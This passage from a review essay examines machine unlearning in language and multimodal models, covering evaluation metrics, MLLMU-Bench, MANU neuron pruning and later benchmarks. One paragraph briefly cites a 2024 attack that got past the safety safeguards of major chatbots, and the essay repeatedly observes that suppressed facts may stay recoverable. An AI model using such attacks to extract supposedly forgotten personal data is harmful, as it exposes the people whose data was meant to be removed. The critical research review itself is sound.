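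Copyright law adds a difficulty that the survey mentions only briefly. As Bogen and colleagues explain, US law protects an author's expression but not the ideas or facts in it, and it allows some copying, for example for parody. Removing everything about a novel from a model would therefore remove much that the model was allowed to use. Courts also have no simple formula for when two works are too similar, so developers have no exact rule to program. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so the information stays somewhere in the system.

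So far, theory gives little assurance that unlearning works. The survey's main example is the proof that models collapse more slowly under NPO, which doesn't show that they have lost any information. A year later, Ren and colleagues still found no theory guaranteeing that methods based on gradient ascent remove the influence of data from a language model.

Unlearning may also fail to last, because developers keep updating their models and new training data can teach a model material similar to what it was made to forget. Deliberate attacks are another threat. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that got past the safeguards of the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models of the time in almost every attempt. Those safeguards came from safety training, so the result is only indirect evidence about unlearning.

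The last problem is that researchers often use another language model to judge whether unlearning has worked. These models can be biased, and their judgments may depend on how the researcher words the instructions. This affects the group's own results, because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge when they tested SKU.

### What a forgetful model should look like

Even with better judges, researchers would still have to decide what to measure. The survey's criterion is whether unwanted outputs have disappeared. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) check whether the unlearned model behaves like one retrained without the data, and the two tests can give different results.

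They first show that a score based on a fixed set of answers can be misleading. TOFU's main measure, forget quality, compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to certain reworded answers. The best possible score is zero. After gradient ascent on 1% of the authors, forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still gave answers from the forget set word for word. With the original answers in place of the reworded ones, the score was −31.05.

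Their alternative, FADE, adds the KL divergences in both directions between the retrained model's answers $P_r$ and the unlearned model's answers $P_u$:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathrm{KL}(P_r \,\|\, P_u) + \mathrm{KL}(P_u \,\|\, P_r)$$

Cho and colleagues estimated this from 100 sampled answers per question, using Meta's LLaMA3.1-8B. All five methods they tested produced models that were further from a retrained model than two retrained models were from each other. With gradient ascent, the model moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on.

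One question asked for the profession of an invented author's father. Three retrained models, which had never seen the answer, made similar guesses and gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability between 15% and 41%. With the unlearning method that came closest to that range, the probability was about one in a billion. Some unlearned models kept repeating a single word, and others declined to answer.

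Refusals and gibberish both count as successful forgetting under the survey's definition, but they are failures under Cho and colleagues' standard, because a model that had never seen the data would have guessed. An unusual refusal might reveal that the model once held something about Ana. A retrained model, on the other hand, might guess $84,000 correctly and so fail the survey's test. Developers usually want the model to refuse harmful questions, though, so imitating an ignorant model would be a strange goal there.

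This is close to the distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw between untraining and unlearning. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the examples that the developer supplies and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the examples of the same behaviour in $D$. The result of untraining should match a model trained on $D \setminus S$, and the result of unlearning should match one trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$. If $S$ contains only examples that the model never memorised, untraining can leave the model almost unchanged, while unlearning may have to change it a lot.

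Methods that are good at one can be bad at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed to be given all the corrupted examples failed badly when given only some.

Their argument supports the survey's decision to make generalizability a goal, since generalizing is the main purpose of unlearning as they define it. But it also means that the goal doesn't fit every request. In the survey's opening example, Ana asks a bank to delete her own record, which doesn't require the model to forget how jobs relate to incomes. The survey's three goals suit the removal of harmful answers better than they suit a request like hers.

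### From unlearning to "knowledge control"

Jiang and Liu have since considered unlearning alongside other ways to adjust a trained model. In July 2026 they were among nine organisers of a tutorial at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in San Diego. *Knowledge Control for Responsible Generative AI* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents unlearning as one of three core ways to make such adjustments. The other two are knowledge editing, which replaces one fact with another, such as an outdated address with the current one, and intervention at inference time, while the model is producing its answer.

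Most of this was already in the survey, which called editing "closely related" to unlearning and treated in-context methods as a type of it. The main change is that *Knowledge Control for Responsible Generative AI* presents interventions at inference time alongside unlearning instead of as part of it. This makes it easier to admit that a method only controls what a model produces, and "control" is a weaker claim than "forgetting". The tutorial's summary still doesn't separate removal from suppression. The group has broadened its 2024 position without withdrawing it. The tutorial lists forgetting, retention and fairness as the things to balance in evaluation, and the first two closely resemble the survey's accuracy and locality.

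## Forgetting people in text and images: MLLMU-Bench and MANU

Under the survey's definition, an output is forgotten only if no prompt can produce it. Prompts to a multimodal large language model (MLLM) can include images as well as text. In LLaVA, an open MLLM, a vision module turns a photo into a series of vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. Someone could therefore get Ana Keller's income by typing her name or by uploading her photo, and the bank would have to block both.

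*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this problem, with 20,754 questions about 500 invented people and 153 celebrities. Half of the questions include a picture, and the rest are text only. The invented people's faces are computer-generated portraits, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a biography for each person, including a salary, medical conditions and the parents' jobs. Because these people don't exist, the model can't have known anything about them beforehand.

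### One invented person

Hiroshi Yamamoto is a biomedical engineer who was born in Kyoto, lives in Berlin and earns $110,000 a year. He goes through three stages.

1. **Fine-tuning.** Liu and colleagues train the model on all 500 invented people. Shown Hiroshi's photo, it now gives his salary correctly.
2. **Unlearning.** They pick 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people at random as the forget set and apply an unlearning method. At 10%, the model should forget 50 people and remember 450.
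3. **Testing.** They question the model about four groups. The forget set covers Hiroshi and the others to be forgotten. The test set covers the same people, with reworded questions and new images of their faces in different poses. The retain set covers the other invented people, and the celebrity set covers real people the model knew before fine-tuning.

The questions are multiple choice, free response, or fill-in-the-blank. Liu and colleagues score free responses by their word overlap with the correct answer and by GPT-4o's rating of their accuracy. Fill-in-the-blank answers count only if they match the correct answer exactly.

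After gradient ascent, the model gave Hiroshi's salary as $85,000. After NPO it still gave $110,000, and an instruction not to reveal personal information didn't prevent that answer either. Gradient ascent also damaged the model's knowledge of Diane Everett, an invented conductor in the retain set. She was born in Cardiff and lives in Vienna, but when asked where she lives, the model answered that she was born in Wellington, New Zealand.

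As in the survey, wrong answers, refusals and irrelevant replies all count as forgetting. Liu and colleagues say in one place that the ideal model would not answer questions about forgotten people, and in another that it would guess at random, which is a different goal.

### How selective the older methods were

The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B when 10% of the invented people are to be forgotten. "Gradient difference" combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and "KL penalty" combines gradient ascent with a KL divergence term.

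| Method | To be forgotten | To be kept | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 43.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% |
| Gradient difference | 41.6% | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.8% | 39.9% | 45.6% |
| NPO | 47.4% | 44.8% | 47.9% |
| Privacy instruction | 48.4% | 46.0% | 51.6% |

Gradient ascent was barely selective. The model lost 5.3 points on the people to be forgotten and 4.8 on the people to be kept. The benchmark's totals work out at about ten multiple-choice questions per person, or 500 for the forget set, so the half-point difference is two or three questions. The model lost even more (9.2 points) on celebrities, who were not part of the unlearning. Gradient difference better separated the two groups of invented people, but with it the model lost 10.9 points on celebrities.

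The results for 5% are less reliable. Several are identical to two decimal places for LLaVA and Idefics2-8B, the other model in the study, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

It is also hard to tell how much the models forgot. The paper's sample questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Before unlearning, the model scored only 49%, so it hadn't learned the profiles very well. After gradient ascent, it still scored almost 19 points above chance.

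But chance may be too low a baseline. One question asks where Hiroshi studied and offers Kyoto University, Harvard and the Technical University of Munich. A model that had never seen his profile might well pick Kyoto from his name or face. Liu and colleagues could have checked this with the reference model in their version of NPO, which is fine-tuned on the retain set alone. They give no test scores for it, so it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from memory and how much from guessing from such cues.

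### Two routes to one fact

Liu and colleagues also tested whether removing a fact using images with text, or text alone, removes it for both kinds of input. They ran gradient ascent once on each. On multiple-choice questions, the image-and-text version worked better than the text-only version when the question included a picture, but worse when it didn't. So a model might no longer give Hiroshi's salary when it is shown his photo, but still give it when someone types his name.

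Unlearning from text alone removed more from free answers and filled-in blanks, with or without a picture. But it wasn't a good solution, because it also did more damage to what the model knew about other people, and the model collapsed sooner. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't find the cause of this gap.

A year later, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that different kinds of input activate different neurons, so unlearning from one kind can miss neurons that another uses. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the model's layers, and its activation is usually close to zero.

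### How MANU chooses neurons

Modality Aware Neuron Unlearning (MANU) needs no further training. It runs the model on questions from the forget and retain sets, records the activations in both the language and vision modules, and switches off selected neurons.

MANU rates each neuron's importance on a set of questions by adding up four measures. Three of them compare the two kinds of input:

$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|\bar{Z}_m - \bar{Z}_t|}{\bar{Z}_m + \bar{Z}_t} \qquad I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{|N_m - N_t|}{N_m + N_t} \qquad I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{|Q_m - Q_t|}{Q_m + Q_t}}$$

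The subscript $m$ stands for questions with an image and $t$ for text-only questions. $\bar{Z}$ is the average size of the neuron's activation, $N$ is the number of questions on which the activation exceeds a threshold, and $Q$ is the sum of the squared activations. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. The fourth measure, $I_{\text{var}}$, rises with the variance of the activations within each kind of input. Liu and colleagues say it shows how differently a neuron responds to the two kinds, but its formula doesn't compare them.

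If a simplified neuron that is either off (0) or on (1) is on for 80 of 100 questions with images and 20 of 100 without, its mean activations are 0.8 and 0.2. Then $I_{\text{abs}} = 0.6/1.0 = 0.6$, $I_{\text{freq}}$ is also 0.6, and $I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$. Including the variance measure, its importance is about 2.5.

A second neuron is on for 50 questions of each kind, so both means are 0.5. The first three measures are zero, so the total of about 0.7 comes entirely from the variance measure.

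MANU then divides each neuron's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set:

$$S_n = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n)}$$

A neuron with an importance of 2.5 on the forget set and 0.7 on the retain set scores about 3.5. MANU ranks all neurons by this score and sets the weights of the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 2%, to zero.

This seems an odd way to find shared knowledge. Suppose a neuron helps store facts about the people the model should forget, and is active equally often whether a question shows a face or gives a name. Removing it could stop the model from recalling those facts for both kinds of question, yet three of the four measures are zero for it on the forget set. MANU can still select it, because the variance measure contributes to the score and the score is a ratio, but the outcome may depend on chance features of the retain set.

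For example, suppose the neuron is on for half the forget questions of each kind and for only two of 200 retain questions. Its importance on the forget set is then about 0.7. If one of those two retain questions has a picture and the other doesn't, the neuron's importance on the retain set is tiny and its score is above 5. If both have pictures, the three comparison measures reach their maximum of 1 and the score drops to about 0.2. MANU would probably remove the neuron in the first case and keep it in the second, although the neuron is equally specific to the forgotten people in both.

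Real activations vary more smoothly, so the jumps would usually be smaller. Still, MANU may work partly by cutting the separate routes to a fact and leaving the shared part in place, which would be closer to suppression than removal. Liu and colleagues don't report results without any of the four measures, so this possibility is untested.

### What pruning achieved

These are MANU's results on the same test as before, with the change from the original model in brackets.

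| Neurons switched off | To be forgotten | To be kept | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38.4% (−10.8) | 44.9% (−1.8) | 48.0% (−3.8) |
| 5% | 37.8% (−11.4) | 41.6% (−5.1) | 45.0% (−6.8) |
| 10% | 34.8% (−14.3) | 34.2% (−12.5) | 43.1% (−8.7) |

At 2%, MANU was far more selective than any of the older methods. It removed twice as much as gradient ascent and did less than half as much damage to the model's knowledge of the people to be kept. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy fell for both kinds of input, which was the method's purpose.

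However, the model still scored 13 points above chance on the people it should have forgotten, and pruning more neurons hardly helped. Raising the share of pruned neurons from 2% to 10% lowered the score on the forget set by another 3.6 points, but lowered it on the retain set by 10.7. At 10%, MANU was about as unselective as gradient ascent. Liu and colleagues call the work "a preliminary study" and say they have not yet found the best balance. They also haven't tested whether MANU withstands deliberate attacks.

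### Later tests

Other researchers quickly adopted MLLMU-Bench. *PULSE* (2025) describes it as one of the earliest benchmarks for unlearning in multimodal models and reuses its fictional people. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival to MANU, uses it for most of its detailed experiments. Small changes in the training settings often made the model collapse on CLEAR, a similar benchmark, while results on MLLMU-Bench were steadier. New methods, including *CUSE* (2026), still use MLLMU-Bench.

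One extension tests models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may leave Hiroshi's salary out of its answer but mention it in its reasoning. In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) added step-by-step reasoning to the questions in MLLMU-Bench and measured how often the model's reasoning revealed a forgotten fact. They averaged how often the reasoning contained the exact words and how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it implied the fact, as "He lives in Tokyo" implies Japan. They presented the work at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in June 2026.

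MANU did badly on this measure. For LLaVA with 10% to be forgotten, leakage fell from 79.2% before unlearning to 73.8% after MANU, which was still the highest of the seven existing methods compared. The reasoning also mentioned fewer facts about the people to be kept (71.2%, down from 80.5%), a larger drop than on the forget set. Li and colleagues' own method, R-MUSE, reduced leakage to 41.3%. It pushes the model's activations towards a refusal during answering without changing its weights, so the facts presumably stay in the model.

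The other scores in this comparison need caution. According to the *Supplemental Material of Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, all the training-based methods started from the same newly fine-tuned models. Yet on this split, the accuracy and word-overlap scores for the methods that Liu and colleagues had already tested match the published ones, apart from rounding and one figure. The twelve scores listed for MMUnlearner, another 2025 method, are identical to those Liu and colleagues reported for the privacy instruction. So only the leakage scores are new evidence about MANU, and the comparison probably shows nothing about how well MMUnlearner forgets.

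### Knowledge the model already had

Results on invented people may not apply to real ones. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, criticise MLLMU-Bench and similar benchmarks for testing facts that researchers had only just added by fine-tuning. They expect such facts to be easier to remove than those a model learned in its original training, which are more entangled with its other knowledge. When they applied NPO to both kinds, accuracy on the newly added facts dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the older facts fell much more slowly.

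They also give a theoretical argument. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the model's knowledge of a target must fall, and $K$ the most that this knowledge can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must then move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. If $\mu$ measures how steeply other knowledge declines as the weights move, and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much it could improve at first, the loss of other knowledge is at least

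$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough. The result depends on assuming that every change to the weights carries this penalty, which Chew and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

They point out that a developer can remove newly added facts without losing anything else by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. But in MLLMU-Bench this would also erase the 450 invented people whom the model should remember. The benchmark is therefore harder than this part of the argument suggests, though the NPO experiment still indicates that forgetting invented people is easier than removing real knowledge.

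Chew and colleagues' own benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They tuned each method separately and tested it on pictures and questions not used for unlearning. MANU came sixth of nine methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and fifth on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Averaged over the study's six scores, MANU lowered LLaVA's results by 18.5 points on the things to be forgotten and 10.6 on those to be kept. Qwen3-VL's results fell by 39.2 and 16.1 points. MANU was still selective, but much less so than on MLLMU-Bench.

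Gradient difference, which MANU had beaten on MLLMU-Bench, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL. Part of its lead on LLaVA may come from training on the retain set, which raised the average there from the original model's 56.8 to 62.6. MANU only switches neurons off, so it can't gain from such training. But gradient difference also lowered LLaVA's average on the material to be forgotten to below 2, compared with 42 for MANU. No method did well on everything, and Chew and colleagues conclude that the problem remains unsolved.

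GEMMU also gives independent evidence of uneven forgetting. The RMU method cut Qwen3-VL's multiple-choice accuracy from 88.8% to 2.5% on questions with pictures, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% on text-only questions. The model lost the ability to recognise the things pictured but kept the facts about them. MANU reduced scores more evenly. On Qwen3-VL, they fell by 51% with pictures and 57% without, and on LLaVA by 40% and 25%. This supports Liu and colleagues' claim that MANU affects both the image and text routes, despite the weaknesses of its importance measures.

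Huo and colleagues wanted uneven forgetting, so they designed MMUnlearner to erase only the visual knowledge of a person or thing and keep what the model knows from text. This would suit a company that wants its assistant to stop identifying strangers in photographs, but it wouldn't help Hiroshi if he wanted his salary deleted, because anyone who knew his name could still ask the model for it.

MLLMU-Bench also removes all 50 people at once, whereas real requests to be forgotten would arrive at different times. *MLUBench* (2026) reports that repeated unlearning does severe, cumulative damage to both forgetting and usefulness in multimodal models.

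Many people might want a model to forget only one fact about them. MLLMU-Bench treats everything about a person except the name as private, and Liu and colleagues suggested that future work try removing single details, such as a home address. *PPU-Bench* (2026) has since tested such partial unlearning with real-world data.
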